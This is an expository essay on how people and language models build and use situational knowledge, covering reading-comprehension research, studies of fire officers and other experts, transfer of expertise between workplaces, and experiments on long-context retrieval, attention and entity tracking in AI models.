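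General knowledge of how such events usually go also affects integration, but it doesn't fully determine the outcome. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, describes a simulation of a story about a woman who becomes annoyed on a trip to the grocery store. Knowledge of grocery shopping became the most active element and linked the sentences, but the woman's annoyance, which isn't part of ordinary shopping, remained in the result.

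### Keeping the model up to date

As a situation changes, a reader has to keep revising their model of it. Zwaan and Radvansky describe two models, one of the current sentence and an integrated one of everything read so far, and updating means linking them. They suggest that readers keep the integrated model in long-term working memory and hold a few cues in mind to retrieve the relevant parts.

*The construction of situation models in narrative comprehension* (Zwaan, Langston and Graesser, 1995) introduced the *event-indexing model*, in which readers keep track of each event's time, place, people, causes and goals. The more of these a new event shares with the relevant part of the reader's existing model of the situation, the easier the event is to add.

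Zwaan gave people stories in which the next event happened a moment, an hour or a day later. Readers recognised a word for an event from before the jump more quickly after "a moment later" than after the longer jumps. An hour slowed them about as much as a day, even when the characters would still have been at the same reception an hour later.

In experiments by Daniel Morrow, Gordon Bower and others, people memorised a map of a building and then read about someone walking through it. Readers responded fastest to objects in the room the character had reached, and more slowly to objects in rooms the character had passed through.

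**People.** Readers slow down when a character they know to be a vegetarian orders a hamburger, even several sentences after learning about the diet.

If a character wants to knit a sweater, readers can easily recall that goal until she has finished. After that, the goal is harder to recall, but still easier than details that never mattered to the plot.

People read a sentence more slowly when its causal connection to the previous one is weaker. But they later remember moderately connected pairs of sentences best, apparently because they had to work out the connection themselves. When experimenters asked readers to write a sentence linking each pair, they no longer remembered the moderately connected pairs better than the others.

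Integration also makes knowledge easier to retrieve. Radvansky and colleagues had people memorise sentences that placed objects in locations. If a potted palm was in both the hotel and the museum, people took longer to confirm either fact, because the facts belonged to separate situations that competed in memory. Learning about several objects in the same museum caused no such delay. The maintainer can therefore know many facts about the mail server without each new one slowing her recall, provided that they fit into a single model.

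People can update a situation model by adjusting parts of it or by replacing it with a new one. *Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* concludes from behavioural and brain data that these two processes use different mechanisms. Richter and Singer (2017) note that readers often fail to update or revise their models when they should. For example, someone who has learned that an old server is gone may still reason as if it were there.

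### What prior knowledge adds

The quality of a situation model depends heavily on what a person already knows about the subject. Schneider, Körkel and Weinert, in *Expert Knowledge, General Abilities, and Text Processing*, describe a 1979 experiment in which George Spilich and colleagues gave people a passage about a baseball game. People who knew baseball well recalled more of the passage, and more of what they recalled mattered to the game. Those who knew less remembered unimportant details as often as important ones. The experts sometimes substituted one detail for another, while the novices recalled events that the rules of baseball don't allow.

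The experts may have been better readers. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) separated reading ability from knowledge of baseball. They tested the baseball knowledge of 624 pupils aged about 12 to 14, and chose 64 whose scores on that test and in reading comprehension were each in the top or bottom 30 per cent. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts. After each part, the pupil acted out the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it, then summarised the whole account at the end.

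| Group (16 pupils each) | Correct moves, of 40 | Ideas retold, of 197 | Ideas in summary, of 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
| Poor readers who knew baseball | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers who knew little baseball | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers who knew little baseball | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball easily outdid good readers who didn't. Teachers and writers often cite this result as proof that knowledge can stand in for reading skill, but *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on the reading researcher Mark Seidenberg's website, cautions against making so much of a small study. That caution is justified, because although Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability across all their measures combined, the good readers scored higher in every column of the table. In the retelling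 task, good readers led poor readers by an average of 19 ideas, which is hard to attribute to chance. Readers who knew baseball led those who didn't by 64. So reading skill probably helped, but much less than knowledge.

Joachim Körkel found a similar pattern with soccer among 185 German schoolchildren. Third-graders who knew the game recalled 54 per cent of the ideas in a story about a match, against 42 per cent for seventh-graders who didn't. The gap narrowed when the children filled in blanks in the story, and it vanished on a test of recognising sentences. Körkel also wrote a version that spelled out what readers otherwise had to infer. This version helped the novices but not the experts, who had been supplying the missing information themselves.

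There is less evidence of this kind from professionals. Morrow and colleagues found in 1992 that pilots were better than non-pilots at working out whom a pronoun referred to in stories about flying, but no better in ordinary stories. This suggests their advantage came from knowing about aviation rather than reading more carefully.

### How much readers leave out

These findings do not mean that people build a full model of everything they read. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers track where things are unless asked to, and tracking locations makes them read much more slowly. The people who followed a character through a building had memorised its map beforehand. Readers do pay attention to location when it could affect what happens. In one experiment, they kept a pushpin in mind more readily if a character might step on it.

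Readers also leave out things that seem obvious. People who have read that a man pounded a nail into a wall often recall a hammer, and early researchers took this as a sign that people had pictured one while reading. Corbett and Dosher showed in 1978 that people added the hammer when they recalled the sentence. The turtle experiment is open to the same doubt, because listeners may not have worked out where the fish was until they heard the question. Reading times are better evidence, since experimenters measure them while the person is still reading.

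The model people build also depends on their purpose. Readers normally infer why a character acts, but in an experiment by Singer and Halldorson they stopped when their task was to proofread. Similarly, a programmer who skims the notice about the new server for any mention of downtime may never connect the notice with the resend job.

### A situation model and a store of facts

Franz Schmalhofer and colleagues ran an experiment, also analysed by Kintsch and colleagues, that separates understanding a text from being able to repeat it. They gave 39 people short introductions to the programming language LISP. About half had never programmed. The others knew another language, Pascal, so they had a general idea of what a function is. One text explained that the function FIRST extracts the first item from a combined item.

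The programmers and novices then judged whether test sentences were true, answering repeatedly over several seconds. Both groups did about equally well on sentences copied from the text, at 93 and 94 per cent correct. They differed on true sentences that readers had to infer, such as one saying that FIRST produces a single item. The programmers accepted these more often the longer they thought. The novices tended to accept them at first, probably because the words were familiar, and then became less sure. Kintsch and colleagues could account for both patterns by setting every link in the novices' situation model to zero and leaving their wording and propositions intact.

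Tests of AI agents depend on the same distinction. If an agent has read that the resend job waits ten minutes for a receipt and that the new server takes fifteen minutes to send one, it could answer "How long does the job wait?" by copying a number. To say whether a twelve-minute wait would stop the duplicates, it has to combine the two facts and work out that receipts would still arrive three minutes late. A good test would also include false statements in familiar words, such as one that puts the fish beneath the log when the turtles are beside it. And if the company went back to the old server, which sends receipts promptly, the agent should stop expecting duplicates even though its files still contain the note about fifteen minutes.

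## Field studies of experts at work, and six requirements for deep knowledge

People at work rarely know which of the things they have learned they will need next, unlike a chess player in a laboratory, who knows that a memory test is coming. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues began to study how *fireground commanders*, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire, use their experience when they have only seconds to act.

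### How fire officers decide

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers arranged the events on a timeline and looked for *decision points*, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 of these in 32 incidents.

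The researchers had expected the officers to describe hard choices, but the officers mostly said they hadn't been choosing at all. To establish that there was an alternative, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest one themselves or ask what a novice might foolishly try.

At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. The officer had to invent a course of action at 11 points and compared options at 18. Eight of those 18 comparisons came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had dealt with. Nearly four in five decisions took less than a minute.

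Officers rarely thought of a particular earlier fire. The interviewers asked about this specifically and found only three cases. In one, an officer noticed a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, hundreds of house fires had merged into a general idea of how house fires develop, which the researchers call a *prototype*.

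They summarised the process as the *recognition-primed decision model*:

1. The officer matches the situation to a prototype, using his goals, what he can see and hear, and what he knows about causes.
2. The prototype provides expectations about what will happen next, and a short queue of actions with the most typical one first.
3. He considers the first action, often by imagining how it would go. If it seems to work, he orders it. If it has a flaw, he adjusts it or moves on to the next action in the queue.

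According to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first.

In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. The officer imagined turning her over to attach the usual harness, which fastens from the front, but saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can buckle from behind. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer's experience had quickly given him a workable option, but he realised only later that there was a better one, which was simply to tie a rope to her wrists.

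The expectations can matter as much as the actions. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do.

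The interview method has clear weaknesses. The officers described events from memory, and an officer who weighed two options in a few seconds might not remember doing so. The researchers often had to infer what the alternatives were, and they did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way. Every officer had at least 12 years' experience, so there were no novices for comparison. The study examined how officers decided but did not assess whether they decided well. However, the interviewers looked for signs of comparison first and accepted other explanations only when they found none.

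### Measuring situation awareness

To recognise a situation, an officer first has to know what is going on. Mica Endsley divides this situation awareness into three levels, which are perceiving, understanding and projecting. In one of Klein's cases, a fire started in the basement of an apartment building. The officer at first thought he could contain it, but he saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front (perceiving). He realised that the fire had climbed the laundry chute to the fourth floor and spread along the hall (understanding), and that he could no longer contain it without great risk to the people inside (projecting). He switched from putting out the fire to searching the building, and called for more crews. The researchers counted a change in an officer's awareness only when new information changed his goals, as it did here. Most incidents had three to five such changes.

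Endsley measured the levels more directly with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Researchers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and question the operator. They might ask a pilot for the current altitude (perceiving), whether the aircraft has enough fuel for its route (understanding), and which other aircraft will soon come too close (projecting). They compare the answers with the simulator's record.

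This method avoids relying on people's opinions of their own awareness, but because the screens are blanked, it also tests memory. A pilot who always knows where to look for the altitude may not bother to memorise it. The same problem arises with an AI agent that can't state a fact but knows which file to open.

### When experience produces skill

Long experience doesn't always produce good judgement. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman watched and interviewed candidates for officer training, and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

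Kahneman went on to study errors of judgement, while Klein studied experts' successes. In 2009 they worked together to determine when intuition deserves trust. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they define skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information from memory that provides the answer. This requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and an adequate opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions develops only under particular conditions.

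The cues can be valid even if the expert can't name them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff. So some unspoken knowledge can be written down, but asking experts to list what they know may not be enough to get it.

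A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players learn to recognise favourable bets, although they lose some of them. Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, a physician often predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then felt their tongues to check. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

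In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop expertise. His list of good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. His list of poor performers included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were expert in only some of their tasks. Auditors may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud.

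The maintainer of the billing program probably has a similar mixture of abilities. She has diagnosed many faults and soon learned whether each repair worked. She may have decided on only two major redesigns, whose effects took years to appear and had many possible causes. Her ten years should make her a good judge of faults, but not necessarily of redesigns. She can't tell the difference from how confident she feels because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

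It is often hard to tell in advance whether an environment is regular enough. When Philip Tetlock began studying experts' long-term political forecasts, it wasn't obvious that the experts would do no better than people who simply read newspapers. That became clear years later. If the only evidence that a field is irregular is that its experts fail, irregularity can't explain their failure. The case of the nurses is stronger because researchers identified the actual cues.

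The amount of practice also predicts performance less well in some fields than in others. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined 88 studies of *deliberate practice*, meaning activities designed to improve performance. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the variance in games, about a fifth in music and sports, and around 1 per cent in professions. Its effect was larger for more predictable activities. Anders Ericsson objected that many of the studies counted activities that weren't deliberate practice as he defined it. The figures also describe differences between people, not how much each person gained from practice. If every surgeon in a study has practised for years, practice may explain little of the difference between them, even though none of them could operate without it.

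### Expertise that doesn't travel

If part of an expert's ability is knowledge of one place, the same person should do worse elsewhere. Heart surgeons are a good test because some operate at several hospitals. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, found that surgeons had worse results at hospitals where they had less experience, regardless of their overall experience. They attributed this to unfamiliarity with each hospital's staff, structures and routines. Surgeons might also take more of their patients to hospitals where they already get good results, which could explain part of the difference.

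Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 leading stock analysts at 78 American investment banks, using a magazine's annual rankings in which money managers score the analysts they find most helpful. Analysts who changed banks did about 20 per cent worse on average and hadn't recovered five years later, even though analysts who move usually keep the same city, industry and clients. Yet 85 per cent of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

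The bank's resources explain some of this. One analyst spent three days getting information that an assistant at the old bank could have obtained in an hour. New colleagues could also be resentful and withhold information. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper from the same research, therefore compares analysts by the kind of move they made. Performance declined most among those who went to a weaker bank. Those who went to a bank of similar quality did worse for two years, and those who went to a better bank or took their team with them had no significant decline.

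Analysts who moved between similar banks gave up few resources, so their two-year drop in performance is the best evidence here that analysts lose useful local knowledge when they move. Their recovery suggests that they gradually replaced it. But the analysts who took colleagues along show that some of what looks like an individual's knowledge is spread across a team.

*In with the Old?* (Keller, Kehoe and colleagues, 2021) compared 2,053 former employees who returned to a large health care organisation with 10,858 people it hired from outside for the first time. The returning employees performed better in their first job after coming back. Their advantage was greater in jobs that required a lot of coordination and in units that were likely to resist outsiders.

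The returners had done no better than other employees the first time, which suggests the organisation hadn't simply rehired its best people. Working for the same manager again helped them, but they also had an advantage under a new one. Several earlier studies had found little benefit from rehiring, which makes sense if local knowledge matters more in some jobs than others. Keller and colleagues also cite research by Matthew Bidwell, who found that outside hires took two to three years to perform as well as people promoted from within.

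New software developers seem to catch up sooner, at least by some measures. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2015) reports that new developers at Microsoft often took weeks or months to become as productive as their colleagues. But counting finished tasks can make the learning period look too short. The number of tasks developers completed per month levelled off within a few months on three small and medium projects, and within a year on a large one. After adjusting for task difficulty, researchers found that productivity was still rising at the end of three years. Developers also took on work that mattered more to customers and to the rest of the system. *Engineering onboarding programs*, a practitioner's essay, likewise says that the most effective engineers keep getting more productive after years at a company.

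### Outside contractors and a repository's own maintainers

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, has the most direct comparison for software. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took real requests for changes to one of METR's own *repositories*, the collection of files that makes up a software project. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took, then gave some of the same work to skilled outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. That range rests on only four tasks:

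| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes | Ready to use |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | About 5.5 | 93 minutes | Needed further changes |
| Half of a two-part request | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes | Ready to use, but on a slightly different version of the task |
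| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 88 minutes | Usable, with small flaws |

The ratios vary widely, but the extra time is always between about one hour and an hour and a half. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting oriented than a general slowness that would lengthen every task in proportion. Some of it may have nothing to do with the repository. In recordings of other contractors on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the researchers saw them spend between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone with a week's work to do would spend that time only once.

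Longer tasks might bring other problems, such as a bad design choice that a maintainer would have avoided. We can't tell from this experiment, because the researchers have no contractor's time to compare for the one task that took a maintainer almost four hours. The experiment is good evidence that familiarity saves a lot of time on small jobs, but it doesn't justify assuming that a month-long project would take a newcomer 18 times as long.

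Kwa and colleagues also gave the requests to three AI models from 2024. Contractors' times predicted the models' success better than maintainers' times did. In about 30 attempts, no model properly completed the job of adding comments. Contractors often lacked knowledge of the repository's tools, and one asked "what is DVC?" (a program for managing data). The models had this knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the code. Models have since improved so much that these scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the comparison between contractors and maintainers still holds.

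### The six requirements

The laboratory and field studies suggest that a person or an agent needs six abilities to have deep situational knowledge. The list leaves out methods that only make up for a small working memory, such as grouping digits in fours.

1. **Select what to store by its likely future use.** The waiter JC concentrated on dishes and seats because he would later have to match them. The student who memorised chess positions as pictures could rebuild them, but this didn't teach her to play. The evidence is fairly thin, because it comes from a few trained individuals, and none of the workplace studies measured what experts chose to remember. An agent with cheap storage can be less selective than a person. But the rule about the last week of the quarter will never reach a file unless someone realises that it may matter later.

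2. **Store it quickly and durably.** The tests on interrupted chess players and on Steve Faloon leave little doubt that experts can do this, although psychologists disagree about how. Speed matters to people partly because they would otherwise forget within seconds, which isn't a problem for software that saves a log. The work does require durability, since local knowledge takes months or years to build up.

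3. **Bring back the right item from cues present at the moment of need.** This has some of the strongest support. Chess masters recall real positions far better than random ones, and Faloon kept improving after a student without a retrieval structure had stopped. The fire officers and nurses suggest that the same ability matters at work, though interviews can't prove which cue prompted a memory. An agent could do without it only by rereading everything that might be relevant each time.

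4. **Combine items into a situation model that supports inference.** Decades of experiments on reading support the idea that people do this, and the officer at the apartment fire did it when he connected the smoke at the eaves with the laundry chute. How detailed these models usually are is less certain, because people often leave out what they don't expect to need. The work clearly requires some such model, as the case of the duplicate invoices shows.

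5. **Update without confusing old and new.** The evidence for this comes mainly from people's failures. Faloon sometimes mixed up lists, and readers go on using information after learning that it is out of date. Keller and colleagues cite a study by Gina Dokko and colleagues in which habits from a previous employer could hold people back in a new job. Interference from old knowledge is well established, but there is much less evidence that long experience in one place protects against it. The requirement therefore comes from the fact that workplaces change, and an agent might need to do better than people here.

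6. **Improve through practice with feedback.** Faloon's two years of training show how far one person can improve at a task with immediate feedback, and the developers' results suggest that people can go on improving at a job for years. Shanteau's lists give good reason to think that experience alone isn't enough, but how much practice contributes to differences between professionals remains disputed. For an agent, feedback helps with later work only if it changes something that the agent will use in a later session.

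## Experiments on long context

The simplest way to give an AI agent knowledge of a workplace is to put the relevant documents into its context window. Leading models can now take in up to a million tokens at once, or very roughly 750,000 words. How much the documents help depends on how well the model finds and combines the information in them.

### How a model finds things in its context window

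Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called *attention*. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a *query*, which represents the information that would be useful at that point, a *key*, which represents what the token is relevant to, and a *value*, which is the content it passes on. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and gives each one a weight:

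wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and each is a list of d numbers. To get q · kᵢ, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so the total is large when they match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. The exponential function makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. Together, these last two steps are called *softmax*. The model then averages the values using these weights.

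Suppose someone asks how soon the new mail server sends receipts. To keep the example small, each line of text is one token, and the four numbers in a list stand for receipts, speed, the new server and food. The query is (2, 2, 2, 0).

| Line in the context window | Key | q · k | Score (q · k / 2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new server sends receipts after fifteen minutes | (2, 2, 2, 0) | 12 | 6 | 0.71 |
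| Three lines on how fast older servers sent receipts | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.10 each |
| The canteen menu | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

With 30 lines about older servers instead of three, the weight on the right line drops to 0.20, although it still matches better than any other line. About seven lines about older servers together get as much weight as the right line, while it would take about 400 canteen menus to get that much. Adding similar material therefore does far more harm than adding the same amount of unrelated text. Training can reduce the problem by widening the gap between the right line's score and the others. If the right line scored six points more than each of the 30 others, rather than two, its weight would be 0.93.

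Real models have many *attention heads*, each of which does this calculation separately. Their lists are longer and don't have such clear meanings. The models also repeat the process over many layers, so a later layer can use the results of an earlier one.

The model finds a passage in its context by what the passage is about. Steve Faloon instead used a retrieval structure, with cues he had chosen beforehand and could always produce. The model doesn't need this skill to store information, because its context window keeps every token whether or not anyone expects to need it. But its retrieval cues have to come from the text it is currently processing, and similar items compete for attention weight.

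The order of the text also matters because a model normally computes each key using only what came before it. If the notice about the mail server appears before the report of duplicate invoices, the notice's key can't reflect the later question about invoices. The maintainer of the billing program could prepare for such a question when she first learned about the resend job, but a model has to make the connection afterwards. It may do so because its training linked invoices to email, or because it writes out possible causes and the word "mail" in its own reasoning provides a better cue.

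### Recall in very long texts

In early tests, researchers hid one odd sentence, the "needle", in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to retrieve it. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of the input than near either end, a result known as "lost in the middle". According to *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), this doesn't mean the middle can be thrown away, since a passage that is hard to use may still contain the answer. The needle and "lost in the middle" results are now mostly of historical interest. Recent models find simple needles almost perfectly, according to *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026).

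A harder test, MRCR v2, uses a long conversation in which a user makes the same kind of request several times. As *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) explains, the model has to reproduce the reply to a specific request, such as the third. The usual version has eight matching requests, so a model can't succeed just by finding a passage on the right subject.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. In early 2026, AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* reported scores at a million tokens of 18.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36.6 for GPT-5.4 and 78.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released that September, reports 96.3 per cent for inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 100 per cent for inputs half that long. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8 and 91.5. The programmer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI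 may have overcome a persistent problem with long inputs.

That seems right for this kind of recall. But MRCR v2 questions specify exactly which reply to find, while a report of duplicate invoices doesn't mention a mail server. The NoLiMa test is closer to the maintainer's problem. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes its questions as sharing meaning but few words with the relevant passage, so the model can't rely on matching the wording. *Beyond Reward Engineering* cites NoLiMa's 2025 results as evidence that models still depended heavily on shared words. We can't tell from Astra's MRCR v2 scores how much this has changed.

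### Linked facts

Models find facts in a long context more easily than they reason with them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on different tasks at the same context lengths. The model retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly up to 28,000 tokens. When it had to follow a value through six steps, as in "A is 7, B equals A, C equals B", its accuracy fell to about 30 per cent by 16,000 tokens.

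Much stronger models show a smaller version of this gap. In the GraphWalks test, the input is a huge list of links between points, and one task is to find all the points a given number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia reports, from Anthropic's system card of June 2026, that Claude Mythos 5's score on this task fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. (The score is out of 100 and penalises both missing and wrong answers.) On the simpler task of finding the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So at that length the model could find individual links almost perfectly but still made errors when following chains of them.

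Workplace documents are less artificial. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and measured three properties of each:

- *Scope* is the share of the text that contains evidence for the answer. The median was only 0.66 per cent.
- *Dispersion* is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. If a text of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant passages of 300 tokens each, with 40,000 tokens between them, dispersion is 40,000 / 99,400, or about 0.40.
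- *Depth* is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. To say which of two films came out first, a model looks up both dates (one step, since neither depends on the other) and then compares them (a second step).

Four models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, did worse on questions with more evidence, more scattered evidence or longer chains, even when the texts were equally long. Doubling the depth reduced performance about as much as doubling the length. Longer texts also reduced performance more when the evidence was scattered.

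Qin and colleagues call this last decline sharp, but their figures are modest. Moving from a fairly short text to a fairly long one lowered the predicted score by 2.0 percentage points when evidence was widely scattered and 1.1 points when it was close together. Increasing depth over a similar range lowered it by 1.6 points. These effects can add up, since questions with little evidence, placed close together, scored 6.5 points higher than questions with a lot of widely scattered evidence. But these were different questions, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

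Decoys that nearly match the target can cause much larger drops. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked them to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Several leading models from early 2026 did well on the basic tasks, but their performance fell steeply on harder versions, such as one with eight decoy sequences, each with a single pair of words out of order.

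The wording of a question could matter as much as the text. Another task had only one matching run, but when the question asked for all matching runs instead of any one of them, most models became much less accurate, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved a great deal. An agent could avoid this difficulty by writing a short program to check every run. Such a program would be harder to write for a question such as which of eight similar outages had the same cause as today's.

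### The order of events

To know a workplace's history, an agent also has to know what happened when. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and models do this in *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, using Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They showed pairs of 50-word passages to 97 people who had finished the book within the past 30 days and asked which passage came first. Two versions of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, did the same task with the whole novel in their context windows.

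Readers and models scored close to chance when the passages were near each other, and improved as the distance grew. The smaller model did about as well as the readers. The larger one did better at one range of distances, and both got at least 70 per cent right when the passages were far apart.

The models seem to have used something like page numbers. When Pink and colleagues shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot, accuracy hardly changed. They traced the ability largely to one attention head in each model, which retrieved a signal of roughly where in the text a passage had appeared. Removing this signal reduced accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent, and strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

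The similarity to human performance is interesting but not impressive, because the model had every word available while the readers had to rely on what they remembered days or weeks later. An agent with an ordinary search tool could find both passages and compare their positions without error. Knowing where events appear in a text also doesn't explain why one led to another, which the maintainer needs to know to connect Tuesday's change of server with today's duplicates.

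Retrieving only parts of a text can make the order of events harder to recover. In *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory* (Pink, Saxena and Toneva, 2025), the same smaller model performed at chance when a modified form of attention split the novel into episodes and fetched only some of them. It did so even when the right episodes were fetched, probably because they came back without information about when they had occurred. This is a good reason to date the stored notes an agent relies on.

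### Whether models keep a situation model

If a character in a story takes a key out of a box that held nothing else, a reader with a good situation model knows that the box is now empty. Researchers call the ability to follow such changes *entity tracking*.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested entity tracking with short stories in which characters moved objects around. The 48 participants had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to say where one object ended up. In the version without answer choices, accuracy fell from 87 per cent for one object in one place to 65 per cent for three objects moving among three places. The number of things to follow explained the decline, rather than how recently the story had mentioned the object.

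Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024 with about 70 billion parameters, were almost perfect even with four objects and four places. A model with only 410 million parameters matched people when choosing between answers. The models also succeeded when the objects had made-up names, so they weren't just guessing where such objects usually belong. But every question was about the final location of one object, so a model might answer by finding the last place linked to that object in the text, without keeping track of the others.

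In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal workings to see how they produce their answers. Each text in the experiment said what was in each box (for example, "The apple is in Box 0, the peach is in Box 1"), then gave instructions to add, remove or move objects, and ended with an unfinished sentence about what one box contained.

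They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. If the model kept a running record of every box, a probe at the end of the text should have been able to identify where each object was. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects the text had mentioned, against about 12 per cent by guessing. Other probes only had to detect whether an object was in the box the sentence was about, and were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by guessing. The model apparently gathered the facts about one box once it was clear which box mattered.

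The method caused a particular kind of error with removals. The models marked a removed object as something to leave out of the answer, whichever box the question was about, instead of canceling the link between the object and its box. After learning that the company had removed a job from one server, an agent using such a shortcut might fail to list it on a second server where it still runs.

These results are good evidence that a language model can answer questions about a situation without maintaining a full representation of it. They are weaker evidence about current agents, because the models tested were older and had to answer immediately, and the probes could have missed information stored in a more complicated form. An agent that reasons in writing can list the contents of every box after each change and read the list later. Evidence from other kinds of models is mixed. Drożdż and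 Heilbron note that models trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board, while models trained on city routes predicted turns almost perfectly with an incoherent internal map.

People may also wait for a question before they work something out, as in the turtle experiment. But at work, waiting can let a problem reach customers. The maintainer could have predicted the duplicates after hearing that the new server was slow to send receipts, before any customer complained. An agent that connects facts only in response to a question would need someone to ask it what the change might break, or standing instructions to ask itself.

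### Whether a large window makes expert memory unnecessary

Someone who accepts all of this could still object to comparing agents with human experts. Faloon needed his hierarchy of digit groups because people can hold only a few items in mind. The objection is that expertise research describes ways around this limit, which a model with a million-token window doesn't have, so its findings shouldn't be expected to apply.

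Drożdż and Heilbron's stories support the objection, because following more objects made people less accurate but had no visible effect on the larger models. Astra's near-perfect recall and its price also support it. OpenAI's standard rate for Astra is $10 per million input tokens, so rereading a million tokens of history for each fault would cost much less than an hour of a programmer's time.

A larger store still doesn't produce the right cue or combine the information that the cue retrieves. The second student in the digit experiments stopped improving for lack of reliable cues. Anthropic makes a related argument about models in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. A window of n tokens has n² possible pairwise relationships, so doubling the text quadruples them. Anthropic compares models' limited "attention budget" to human working memory and expects irrelevant material to be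 a problem for windows of every size.

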